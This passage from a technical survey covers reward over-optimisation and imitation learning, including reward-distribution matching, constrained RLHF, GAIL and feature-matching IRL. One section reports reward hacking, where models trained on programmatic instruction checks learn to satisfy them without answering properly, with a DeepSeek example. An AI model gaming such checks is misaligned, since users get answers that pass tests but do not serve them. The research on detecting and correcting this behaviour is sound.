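| Trained to match reward | 4.17 | 138 | 99% | 99% | 97% | 87% |
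| Trained to match reward and length | 4.23 | 39.4 | 99% | 99% | 96% | 40% |

Training the model to match the reward of the human examples worked as intended. The two average rewards were 4.17 and 4.14, and the gap between the reward distributions was 0.04. But the model's summaries averaged 138 tokens, compared with 40 for the examples, and the judge rated 87% of them verbose, compared with 41% of the examples. The original model already averaged 115 tokens per summary, and training to match the reward did not shorten them.

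Rita and colleagues add up the differences between each model's four judged scores and those of the examples. The total is 0.76 for the model trained to match the reward and 0.75 for the one trained to maximise it. By this measure, matching the reward made the summaries no more like the examples than maximising it did. Maximising also gave shorter summaries. Rita and colleagues suggest that maximising the reward did no visible damage here because the reward model was good.

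Other methods also produced long summaries. Maximising the reward with a tuned penalty for diverging from the starting model produced summaries of 136 tokens. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Starting from the model fine-tuned on the examples, it increased summary length from 44 tokens to 128.

Only part of the 0.76 is a fault. Verbosity accounts for 0.46, and the remaining 0.30 arises because the judge rated the summaries good, accurate and natural more often than it did the examples. Someone who wants useful summaries would probably keep those differences.

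To correct the length of the summaries, Rita and colleagues made length a second reward to match and rescaled the two rewards before summing them. The summaries shrank to 39.4 tokens on average, and the judge called 40% of them verbose. The total difference fell to 0.30, nearly all of it from the summaries the judge preferred. The more common approach, maximising the reward minus a penalty for each token, also reduced the total to 0.30, but it required a search for the right penalty, whereas the matching method took the balance between quality and length from the examples.

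Rita and colleagues could make this repair because they had noticed the problem and could count tokens. Their printed samples show another change that they did not measure. When trained on the reward alone, the model summarised two posts in the first person, as the posts themselves were written. Its summary of one, about a breakup, begins "I cannot accept the fact". When trained to match length as well, the model used the third person, writing "The narrator is struggling to accept the breakup". Neither reward targets this difference, and none of the judge's questions cover it. Methods that match many features at once can close more such gaps, but people still have to specify which features to match.

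Matching the average reward and average length also did not match their distributions. The gaps for reward and length averaged 0.39, compared with a gap of 0.04 when reward was the only target. The pressure to give all texts the same score may partly explain this.

### How well the reward stands in for behaviour

Rita and colleagues conclude that the distribution of rewards is "a good enough proxy" for aligning a model's behaviour with the examples without showing it the examples. Their results support this for behaviour that the reward measures. The evidence for other behaviour is weak, and the film-review results even count against the conclusion. A model trained to maximise the reward, with a mild penalty for leaving the starting model, overshot real reviews widely, with an average of 2.52 and a gap of 0.51. Yet the judge called 94% of its reviews positive and 74% human-like, closer to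 real reviews on both measures than the reward-matched model. With a stronger penalty, the average was exactly 2.01 and the gap was 0.04, but the judged scores fell to 89% and 66%.

The comparison with direct imitation is more favourable, since matching only the reward, which reflected quality, did better than fine-tuning on the example summaries. Fine-tuning should in principle reproduce everything about the examples, including their reward. In practice, it reproduced their length but scored 0.03 on the reward, and its total difference from the examples was 1.02.

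The judge used in these comparisons is unreliable. In the Wikipedia and film experiments, the first version gave very low scores to human-written texts, so Rita and colleagues added a human example to its instructions. They describe the scores as "highly biased by the prompts" and useful mainly for catching extreme failures. The difference between 68% and 74% may therefore mean little, though the difference between 138 and 40 tokens does not depend on the judge.

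The method's more certain advantage is that a developer knows before training roughly where the reward will end up, whereas the effect of a penalty becomes clear only after a run. However, the method needs an example for every training prompt. Rita and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict what an example would score, but they leave this to future work.

### Stopping each reward at a threshold

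An example's score is a convenient target, but a reward model may become unreliable at a different score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried to find the score at which this happens. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used other measures of language quality and diversity.

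As either reward rose, this stand-in improved and then declined. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point a proxy point and use it as a threshold. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of thresholds differs from the two turning points found separately. Training with the pair found jointly gave better results.

They compared several ways to use the thresholds. The most successful one keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while holding both rewards at their thresholds. Each reward has a weight that rises during training while the reward is below its threshold and falls while the reward is above it. The weight can become negative, which pushes the reward back down. A version that treats the thresholds as minimums did almost as well, although one reward drifted past its threshold. A version that maximises the rewards but does not allow them to exceed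 the thresholds was less stable and did worse.

The remaining version only penalises the squared distance from the thresholds. It resembles Reward Calibration from Demonstration, except that each reward has one target for all prompts. It did worse than the two best versions, which stay as near the original model as the thresholds allow. This may explain part of the difference, but the squared-distance version also used fixed weights, and Moskovitz and colleagues credit much of their success to weights that adjust during training.

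The thresholds have to be fairly accurate. With thresholds 10% too low, performance levelled off early, and with thresholds 10% too high, the model over-optimised. Finding them took ten preliminary runs, although a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single, longer run needed much less computation. Both methods require measuring true quality at least occasionally. Rita and colleagues avoid this by taking the target from examples, but their method can stop optimising too early. In the film reviews, the judge detected no loss of quality in the model that overshot the human reward by a quarter.

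Later work still uses the thresholds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model and uses it as a baseline. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum levels for some rewards while maximising another. Moskovitz and colleagues had pointed out that the theory behind their kind of training covers only the average of the policies produced during training, not the final policy, and the 2026 paper also addresses this weakness.

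### Targets, ceilings and bands since 2025

Exact targets have worked well for length. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) trained a small reasoning model to think for the number of tokens requested in the prompt. The reward was 1 point for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for each token above or below the request, so a miss of 1,000 tokens lowered the reward by 0.3. The average length came within about 3% of the request on maths problems and within 20–40% on unfamiliar subjects. Long and short answers can cancel out in these averages, but on maths most individual answers were also close to the requested length.

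The exact target made the model about 1% less accurate than a comparable model without length control, partly because it used the same number of tokens on easy and hard problems. A second version, which treated the requested length as a maximum, was as accurate as the model without length control and often needed only half as many tokens as the first version.

For rewards that measure quality, the closest later methods mostly keep the reference answer but drop the penalty for beating it. Fu and colleagues subtract the reference answer's score from the model's and pass the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A text that matches the reference's score gets 0.5 and one that beats it by 3 points gets 0.95. Another 3 points add less than 0.05, so the model can still exceed the reference but soon gains little reward by going further. In the setting where plain maximisation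 won 0.1% of comparisons, this method won 70.8%, with answers about a third longer than the original model's. A simple cap on the reward also helped.

*Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic conversation, found that scoring answers against a reference delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. Without the reference, the reward and answer length rose sharply after about 3,000 training samples.

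*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "reward distribution matching" in a quite different sense. It trains a model to write each text with a probability that grows exponentially with the text's reward, so a higher reward always makes a text more likely. The method does not use human scores. The aim is to keep a variety of good solutions instead of settling on one, and on maths benchmarks the method beat two standard reward-maximising algorithms by 10.0% and 5.1%.

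The recent method most similar to Rita and colleagues' replaces the target with a range. It comes from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), which studies requests with extra conditions that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. Training on the check alone teaches models to pass it without answering properly, and even leading models do this. DeepSeek V4 Pro met the five-number condition with "No. 0 1 2 3 4", although it answered the same request well without the condition.

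Yoon and colleagues therefore add a bonus based on how likely the answer is under the original model, given the request without the conditions. A bonus that rose with likelihood brought back the failure from the Wikipedia experiment. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, and their quality, which another model rated from 1 to 10, fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

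Their solution, CALIF, gives a fixed bonus to any answer whose likelihood falls in the band between those of two reference answers, one of which the original model wrote with the conditions and the other without. An answer above the band gets nothing. Quality stayed at 4.01, and the share of answers that met the conditions rose from 22% to 29%. Quality dropped to 3.51 without the upper limit and to 2.16 without the lower one. Making the band somewhat wider or narrower changed little, so it seems to need less precision than the thresholds of Moskovitz and colleagues. However, CALIF gives up part of the score that developers were trying to raise, since training on the check alone got 41% of answers to meet the conditions, at a quality of 2.16.

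## Inverse reinforcement learning by matching average features

An aspiration or a reward model supplies a score to match, but for many tasks nobody can write the score down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of motorway driving. Drivers trade off speed, following distance, lane changes and much else, but few competent drivers could state the exact weight they give each one. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain how they drive.

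Abbeel and Ng used inverse reinforcement learning to train an imitator that matches an expert's average behaviour on a list of features. They proved that the imitator gets almost as much return as the expert even if the inferred reward is wrong. The proof assumes that the list of features includes everything the expert cares about.

### From matched features to a matched return

Each feature is a number between 0 and 1 that describes a state, such as 1 if the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward of a state is a weighted sum of k features,

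w₁φ₁ + … + wₖφₖ,

with unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. They also discount the future, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1.

A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of the features it collects in an average episode. If μ is the list of these totals, the policy's expected return is w · μ, which means each total times its weight, all added up. Suppose the imitator's list μ lies within a distance ε of the expert's list μE. Then their returns differ by

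|w · μ − w · μE| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ − μE‖ ≤ 1 × ε,

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 also have a length of at most 1.

### The algorithm

The expert's feature expectations come from averaging over the demonstrations. The algorithm then starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats four steps:

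1. Find the reward weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin.
2. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
3. Otherwise, train a policy that maximises the reward with those weights.
4. Compute the new policy's feature expectations and add it to the collection.

When the algorithm stops, at least one collected policy comes within ε of the expert's return, but which one depends on the unknown weights. Abbeel and Ng therefore suggest either having a person examine the policies and pick one, or having a program find the mixture of policies whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's. To use the mixture, the imitator draws one policy at random before each episode and follows it to the end, as in the climate lottery. The bound above covers the mixture whatever the weights are, but it does not cover each policy in it.

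A simpler version replaces step 1 with a subtraction. The new weights are the expert's feature expectations minus those of the closest mixture found so far, so they reward features the imitator has too little of and penalise those it has too much of.

### A grid and a motorway

The first experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, about a tenth of which carried a reward. Each feature showed whether the agent was in a particular region, so the true reward was by design a weighted sum of the features. In theory, about 400,000 demonstrations are needed to be 95% sure of coming within 5% of the largest possible return. In practice, a few were enough to come close to the expert. Methods that copied the expert's actions directly needed far more. Two of them never performed as well, because they used the same action probabilities throughout each region even though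 the best action varies within it.

In the second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car went faster than the other traffic and could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. The table shows the share of time spent in collisions and in most of the lanes for three of the styles.

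| Style | Driver | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars | Human | 0.00% | 13.3% | 20.3% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| | Learned | 0.01% | 9.0% | 22.9% | 60.4% | 7.6% |
| Hit as many cars as possible | Human | 11.7% | 6.3% | 46.7% | 47.0% | 0% |
| | Learned | 13.3% | 10.5% | 32.0% | 57.6% | 0% |
| Drive off road, return to hit cars | Human | 6.0% | 0% | 0.3% | 29.1% | 70.6% |
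| | Learned | 5.7% | 0% | 0% | 26.7% | 73.3% |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the learned policies reproduced all five styles. They could not report returns, because no true reward existed. They also picked each policy by inspection, so the table describes single policies, while the bound applies to mixtures of policies. This may explain why the policy that hits other cars spent much less time in the middle lane than the human did.

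The careful policy's collision rate amounts to a tenth of a second in about 17 minutes of driving. The human had no collisions, but drove for only two minutes.

### Past the school on every trip

An imitator can match the expert's average features exactly and still never do what the expert does. Suppose a delivery driver has four routes to a shop. She assigns a penalty of 1 to each kilometre and each turn, and a penalty of 10 to driving past a school.

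| Route | Kilometres | Turns | Passes the school | Cost to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Road | 4 | 6 | no | 10 |
| Ring road | 8 | 2 | no | 10 |
| High Street | 4 | 2 | yes | 16 |
| Mill Lane | 8 | 6 | yes | 24 |

The driver takes Harbour Road and the ring road equally often, so she averages 6 km and 4 turns. The engineers training the imitator list only kilometres and turns as features.

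Suppose the simpler version of the algorithm starts with Mill Lane. On average, the driver travels 2 km less and makes 2 fewer turns than on that route, so the new weights penalise distance and turns equally, and High Street becomes the best route. A mixture that takes each of these two routes half the time averages 6 km and 4 turns. This matches the driver's averages exactly, so the algorithm stops.

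This imitator never takes either of the driver's routes. Its kilometres and turns cost 10 per trip on average, the same as hers, and their average costs would still match under any other weights on those features. But it passes the school every time, which brings its true cost to 20. The imitator's safety depends on the algorithm's arbitrary starting point. If the algorithm had started with Harbour Road, it would have added the ring road next and reproduced the driver's behaviour exactly.

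Adding "passes the school" to the list would fix this, because an imitator that exactly matches the driver's rate of 0% never takes either dangerous route. The average distance would then determine how often it takes each of the other two.

Abbeel and Ng allow for an incomplete list of features. If the omitted part of the reward never exceeds c in magnitude in any state, the imitator falls short of the expert by at most a constant times c, but that constant can be large. With γ at 0.99, the discount weights over a long episode add up to about 100, so the omitted part could add about 100c to the expert's return and subtract about 100c from the imitator's. The bound is therefore useful when the features miss only minor details, but too loose to help much when they miss a serious hazard.

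In the extreme case, where every state-action pair has its own feature, matching average features means matching the whole occupancy measure. The number of demonstrations the theory requires grows slightly faster than the number of features.

Recent work still relies on a complete list of features or a similar assumption. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows the expert to follow a policy that the learner cannot represent, but assumes that the true reward belongs to a class the learner considers. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot estimates which listed features the demonstrations reveal little about and asks people for demonstrations that address them.

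### The most even match

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to avoid choosing arbitrarily among policies that match the expert's average feature totals. From all the distributions over paths that have those averages, they select the one with the highest entropy, which is the most even one. The imitator then favors some paths over others only as much as matching the averages requires.

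The selected distribution has a simple form, known as an exponential tilt. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a path is proportional to

exp(θ₁f₁ + … + θₖfₖ),

where f₁ to fₖ are the path's feature totals and θ₁ to θₖ are weights that training has to find. Training raises a feature's weight when the expert's average is above the model's, and lowers it when the expert's average is below. It settles only when the averages match. The result is one random policy, so nobody has to mix or inspect a collection.

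The rule assigns probabilities to whole paths. Suppose a road forks, and one branch leads straight to the destination while the other splits in two before reaching it. If the three paths have equal rewards, each gets a probability of one third. Earlier models that assigned probabilities to actions at each junction gave the direct path one half and the others a quarter each.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the rule on 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described routes by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, and on 53.0% of trips it shared at least 90%. Always predicting the fastest route scored 72.4%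 and 43.1%, and the best competing model scored 77.7% and 50.8%.

These are clear improvements. But although training matches the drivers' average features, nearly half the predictions still missed more than a tenth of the route. Ziebart and colleagues proposed adding features for the time of day and the weather. Without them, the model cannot represent a driver who avoids one road at rush hour or a steep road in winter.

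The delivery example shows the same limitation. Taking all four routes equally often gives an average of 6 km and 4 turns. This is the most even distribution possible, so the rule selects it. The imitator now passes the school on half its trips, wherever training started, and its average cost is 15. Kilometres and turns do not reflect the driver's preference for avoiding the school, so the rule removes that preference along with the arbitrary ones.

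### Many teachers with similar aims

When the list of features is complete, matching their averages can be about as good as any method. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) studies demonstrations from many teachers who want slightly different things. Each teacher's reward weights equal a common set of weights plus random noise, and each teacher behaves optimally for their own weights. The learner sees one demonstration per teacher and should do well under the common weights.

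Noothigattu and colleagues use as their benchmark a policy that picks a teacher at random before each episode and copies that teacher. They prove that an imitator whose feature expectations are close to the average of the demonstrations earns almost the same return as this benchmark, provided there are enough teachers and the demonstrations are long enough. Both Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and the maximum entropy rule produce such an imitator. The number of teachers required can be large, but Noothigattu and colleagues point out that an earlier system for ethical dilemmas drew on 1.3 million people.

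The benchmark is close to optimal when the noise is moderate. The remaining gap can grow in proportion to the number of features. Adding more teachers does not close it, because most of them are pursuing slightly wrong goals.

No algorithm can beat the benchmark in the worst case. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a choice between three options in which the noise leads exactly a third of the teachers to prefer each one, although one option is best under the common weights. They then add features so that a different set of common weights produces the same split but makes another option best. Because the teachers' choices are the same in both cases, an algorithm cannot determine which option is best, even with infinitely many teachers.

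Better results are possible in less contrived cases. In a simpler setting with a single decision, Noothigattu and colleagues looked for the shared weights that best explain the number of teachers who chose each option. In many of the simulated settings with 500 teachers, this method identified the best option every time, even when that option was the least popular of the three.

The proofs assume that the features capture everything in the reward. Even if a thousand delivery drivers all avoided the school, an imitator that matched only their average number of kilometres and turns could still drive past it.

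### Wrong assumptions about the expert

Some researchers want the inferred reward itself, either to learn what people prefer or to train a policy in a new environment. Inferring it requires an assumption about how people's behaviour follows from their preferences. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how wrong the three most common assumptions can be before optimising the inferred reward leads to different policies from optimising the true one.

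The assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no error. Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better actions exponentially more often, tolerates more. The inferred reward then has the right optimal policies as long as people try every action sometimes and choose the best ones most often. A third assumption, that people trade reward against the entropy of their actions, tolerates more error than the first but less than the second.

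All three need the correct discount factor and a correct model of how actions affect the environment. Suppose someone takes a cup of tea now instead of a cake three steps later. A cake is worth 4 teas to her, but her discount factor γ is 0.5, so the delayed cake is worth only 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5 teas. An algorithm that assumes she acts optimally with a γ of 0.9 infers that 0.9³ cakes are worth at most one tea, so a cake is worth at most 1.37 teas. If it had to choose between two teas and a cake for her now, it would choose the teas, although she would much prefer the cake.

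Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward, but left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the errors and found that very mild mistakes in the assumptions can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Their measure is zero only if two rewards rank all policies in the same order. An ordinary numerical distance would be misleading because doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the ranking, and two tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

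Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments in which more realistic assumptions reduced the error, but they doubt that the problem can be removed entirely outside very narrow settings. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more optimistic result for experts whose behaviour fits a reward close to the true one. In that case, the inferred reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour does, though even unlimited demonstrations don't remove the remaining bias.

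Apprenticeship learning avoids much of this difficulty. Its bound requires only that the imitator's feature expectations match the expert's, so the expert need not be optimal and the inferred reward need not be correct. A wrong model of the environment still matters, because an imitator that matches the expert in a faulty simulator may not match in reality.

Missing information can also mislead the learner. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, standard inverse reinforcement learning infers that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

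An imitator that could not see blood pressure could match the doctors' treatment rates by giving A to a random 25% of patients. It would then choose correctly for

0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5%

of them. Giving everyone B would fail to match the rates but would be right 75% of the time. Benac and colleagues' method cannot recover the missing information. It estimates how much must be missing if the doctors really were acting almost optimally, which can warn researchers not to rely on the data.

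### Fitting the demonstrations and doing the task

In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) argue that learners should aim to do the task acceptably rather than to find the reward that best fits the demonstrations. They call a reward task-aligned if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one. The expert's policy should score well under such a reward but need not score highest, so the best-fitting reward may not be task-aligned.

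The PAGAR method keeps a set of rewards under which the expert does reasonably well. It trains one policy to do well under all of them and uses a second policy to estimate the best possible return under each. The algorithm repeatedly selects the reward with the largest gap between that estimate and the first policy's return, so the first policy cannot rely on a quirk of a single reward.

In small mazes where the agent saw only the area in front of it, PAGAR learned from ten demonstrations with less practice than the two methods it was built on, both of which train a critic that determines what to compare. PAGAR also did better than them when the demonstrations came from one maze and the agent learned in mazes with different layouts. On four simulated robots, adding PAGAR to another imitation method raised the score on three (from 81 to 93 on a running robot, for example) and left the fourth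 unchanged.

Zhou and Li's guarantee requires, among other conditions, that the set include at least one task-aligned reward. In the delivery example, no reward based on kilometres and turns qualifies. Harbour Road and the ring road add up to 12 km and 8 turns, and so do High Street and Mill Lane. Any weights give both pairs the same total reward, so no weights can rank both safe routes above both dangerous ones. PAGAR could help only if some reward in the set depended on the school.

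### Learning the features

Abbeel and Ng and Ziebart and colleagues all chose their features by hand. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to produce the features while the imitator learns. A second network estimates successor features, the discounted feature totals the imitator can expect after taking a given action in a given state.

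At each update, the method subtracts the imitator's expected feature totals from the expert's and uses the difference as reward weights. Abbeel and Ng's simpler algorithm chose its weights in almost the same way, but it trained a new policy to completion each time. Jain and colleagues adjust a single policy slightly and then recompute the difference, which takes much less computation and produces one policy rather than a mixture of policies.

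They tested the method on ten simulated movement tasks, giving it one demonstration from a trained agent and a million steps of practice per task. Its average return, rescaled using the returns of a random policy and the expert, was 16% higher than that of competing methods. It also performed nearly as well with a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, whereas competing methods that rely on critics did considerably worse.

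The features that worked best came from a network trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. Randomly generated features did well on a four-legged robot but poorly on the others. Even with learned features, the guarantee holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can generally ensure this without inside knowledge of the reward. They offer the high returns as evidence that the learned features were rich enough for these tasks.

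That evidence covers only the tasks' built-in rewards. A network that learns to predict movement is unlikely to represent a painted line on the floor, because crossing the line does not affect how the robot moves. If the expert always stayed behind the line, the imitator could match the expert on every learned feature and still cross it.

The version they tested used only the expert's states, so it could learn from video or motion capture without a record of the expert's actions. If two sets of motor commands moved a robot in the same way but one wasted energy, these features would be the same for both. Jain and colleagues note that the method can also handle rewards that depend on actions, but it then needs the expert's actions.

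## Adversarial imitation and the choice of moments

In the delivery example, the imitator drove past the school because the engineers had not listed schools as a feature. Adversarial imitation learning uses a second network, the critic, to find such omissions. The critic searches for a statistic on which the imitator and the expert differ, the imitator changes its policy to remove the difference, and the process repeats. A perfect critic would make hand-picked features unnecessary, but real critics miss some differences and react to others that don't matter. An imitator can therefore pass the critic's test without behaving like the expert.

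### How GAIL works

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, adapted the idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In their method, GAIL, the critic sees pairs of state and action. Some come from the expert's demonstrations and some from the imitator's practice. For each pair the critic outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. Training repeats three steps:

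1. The imitator acts in the environment with its current policy.
2. The critic adjusts D to increase the average of log D over the expert's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the imitator's pairs.
3. The imitator adjusts its policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward that is higher where D is higher.

*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the critic's objective in this form. The best possible D for a pair is the expert's frequency divided by the sum of the expert's and the imitator's frequencies. If the expert turns left at some junction twice as often as the imitator, D is 2/3 for that turn, and the imitator gets more reward by turning left. D equals 1/2 everywhere only when the two frequencies agree on every pair.

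*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) explains that, against such a critic, GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus a bonus for random actions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of two KL divergences, one from each distribution to an equal mixture of both. It stays finite even when the imitator does things the expert never does. For the car that drives at 0 or 100 with probability 0.01 each, it is about 0.007 nats, while the KL divergence with the imitator first is infinite.

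### What the ideal solution matches

Ho and Ermon prove that if inverse reinforcement learning can choose any cost function, the resulting policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. Its expected return, including any penalty for passing a school, therefore equals the expert's, but its worst episodes can still be worse than the expert's.

Ho and Ermon designed GAIL to penalise differences from the recorded data smoothly rather than require an exact match. A finite set of demonstrations covers few of the possible situations, and an imitator that had to match them exactly could not enter any of the others. GAIL also gives a bonus for random actions, so its best policy can differ slightly from the expert's.

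A critic guarantees less if it can compute only weighted sums of listed features. With a weight vector of length at most 1, the largest difference it can find is the distance between the expert's feature expectations and the imitator's. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm minimises the same distance. Ho and Ermon point out that such an imitator generally fails to copy the expert unless the features are very carefully designed.

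The delivery example shows how much the critic's form matters. No weighted sum of kilometres and turns separates the driver's two routes (4 km with 6 turns and 8 km with 2) from the imitator's (4 km with 2 turns and 8 km with 6), because both pairs average 6 km and 4 turns. If the critic can multiply the two numbers, the average product is 20 for the driver and 28 for the imitator, so it would detect the wrong routes without any information about schools. But if the two dangerous routes had the same lengths and numbers of turns as the safe ones, no critic restricted to those numbers could tell them apart.

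### Rewards, future rewards and whose states to compare

Matching is never exact in practice, so Swamy and colleagues work out how much return an imitator can lose when the critic finds only a small difference. In their setting, episodes last T steps and each step's reward lies between −1 and 1. The imitation gap is the expert's expected return minus the imitator's.

The simplest choice is to compare reward moments, the average values of possible reward functions. Suppose the critic considers a class of functions with values between −1 and 1 that includes the true reward and its negative. Suppose also that for every function in the class, the imitator's average per step is within ε of the expert's. Then

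imitation gap = T × (expert's average reward per step − imitator's average reward per step) ≤ εT.

Swamy and colleagues scale the functions differently and get 2εT, which is of the same order. Training the critic requires data on which states the imitator reaches, so the imitator must be run in the environment or an accurate simulator. GAIL belongs to this class.

A critic can instead compare Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it and then following some policy for the rest of the episode. The performance difference lemma, a standard result, gives two ways to write the imitation gap in terms of Q-values.

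In each state the expert visited, one version takes the imitator's Q-value for the expert's action and subtracts the imitator's Q-value for its own action. The gap is the expected sum of these differences. Swamy and colleagues call this off-policy matching because it needs only recorded demonstrations. But a Q-value can be as large as T, so a relative error of ε can reach εT per step and εT² per episode. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded action in each recorded state, is an off-policy method.

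The on-policy version uses the expert's Q-values in the states that the imitator visits. It requires practice in the environment and an expert who can say what they would do in any state the imitator reaches. The bound depends on a recoverability constant, H, which is the most that the expert's Q-value for any action, in any state, can differ from the average Q-value of the actions the expert would choose there. Roughly, H is the number of steps' worth of reward lost to one mistake if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

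| What the critic compares | What it needs | Upper bound on the imitation gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward moments | Environment | order εT | GAIL |
| Off-policy Q-values | Demonstrations only | order εT² | Behavioural cloning |
| On-policy Q-values | Environment and an expert who answers questions | order εHT | DAgger |

DAgger, the example in the last row, repeatedly lets the learner act, has the expert label the states the learner reached, and retrains the learner on those labels.

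### Falling off a cliff

Swamy and colleagues use a small example called CLIFF to show that the differences between these bounds are real. A walker follows a path along a cliff, and one wrong action drops it to the bottom for the rest of the episode. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, each step that ends at the bottom carries a penalty of 1, and the expert never falls. The critic measures the same mismatch, 0.001 per step, in each of the following cases.

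With reward moments, a mismatch of 0.001 means the imitator spends 0.1% of its steps at the bottom. It might fall on the first step of one episode in a thousand. Each fall loses 100 in reward, so the average loss per episode is 0.1, which equals εT.

With off-policy Q-values, the critic evaluates only the states the expert visited, all of which are on the path. Suppose the imitator falls on the first step of one episode in ten. The critic measures a 10% error on that step and none on the other 99, so the average error ε is 0.001. The imitator loses 100 in a tenth of its episodes, or 10 on average, which equals εT². A critic that compared rewards would have measured a mismatch of 0.1, a hundred times as much.

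Asking the expert does not help here. Nobody can climb back, so every action at the bottom is equally bad and the expert's advice there is uninformative. H is 100, and the same imitator again loses 10, or εHT.

If a ladder lets the walker climb back in one step, H falls to 1, because an expert who takes over after a fall loses nothing further. An imitator that slips on the first step of one episode in ten and climbs straight back has a mismatch of 0.001 and loses 0.1. If it stayed at the bottom, it would go against the expert's advice on every step, and the mismatch would rise to 0.1.

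The bound for reward moments looks better than the others, but on a cliff without a ladder a small ε is hard to reach. A walker that errs with a small probability κ on each step loses about

κ × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 5,050κ.

To keep the mismatch at 0.001, and therefore the loss at 0.1, the policy can make only about one mistake in 50,000 steps. Swamy and colleagues conclude that neither matching reward moments nor matching on-policy Q-values reliably prevents errors from compounding when mistakes are permanent.

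Matching reward moments can also be a much harder optimisation problem than matching Q-value moments, because each action changes which states come later. In a branching environment with 3 actions and 20 steps, the learner may have to search about 3.5 billion paths. With Q-values, it chooses among 3 actions at each of 20 given states, or 60 options in total.

The choice of functions matters as well as the choice of states. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone flying through a forest, with an expert that dodged each tree, sometimes left and sometimes right. A learner that matched the expert's average action flew straight into the tree, and so did DAgger, even with the expert's corrections. Their own method succeeded when they chose moments that reflected whether the drone swerved away from the tree, regardless of direction.

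### Repeating a limited set of examples

The bounds assume that the critic's class contains the true reward and that the critic finds the largest difference in that class. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, showed that when the critic is of limited size, GAN training may appear successful while the learned distribution remains far from the real one.

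The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) reports that a critic with p parameters cannot distinguish the real distribution from one with only about p/ε² different outcomes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is the smallest difference in averages that counts.

The reason is similar to why opinion polls work. If a fake distribution repeats only the examples in a large random sample from the real distribution, any single critic's average over the sample is close to its average over the whole distribution. A network with few parameters can represent only a limited number of substantially different critics, so a somewhat larger sample makes the averages close for all of them at once.

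For a critic with 10,000 parameters and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives about a million outcomes. A random sample of a million driving situations would cover most ordinary trips, but it would probably omit any given situation that occurs once in a hundred million, and the critic could not detect the omission.

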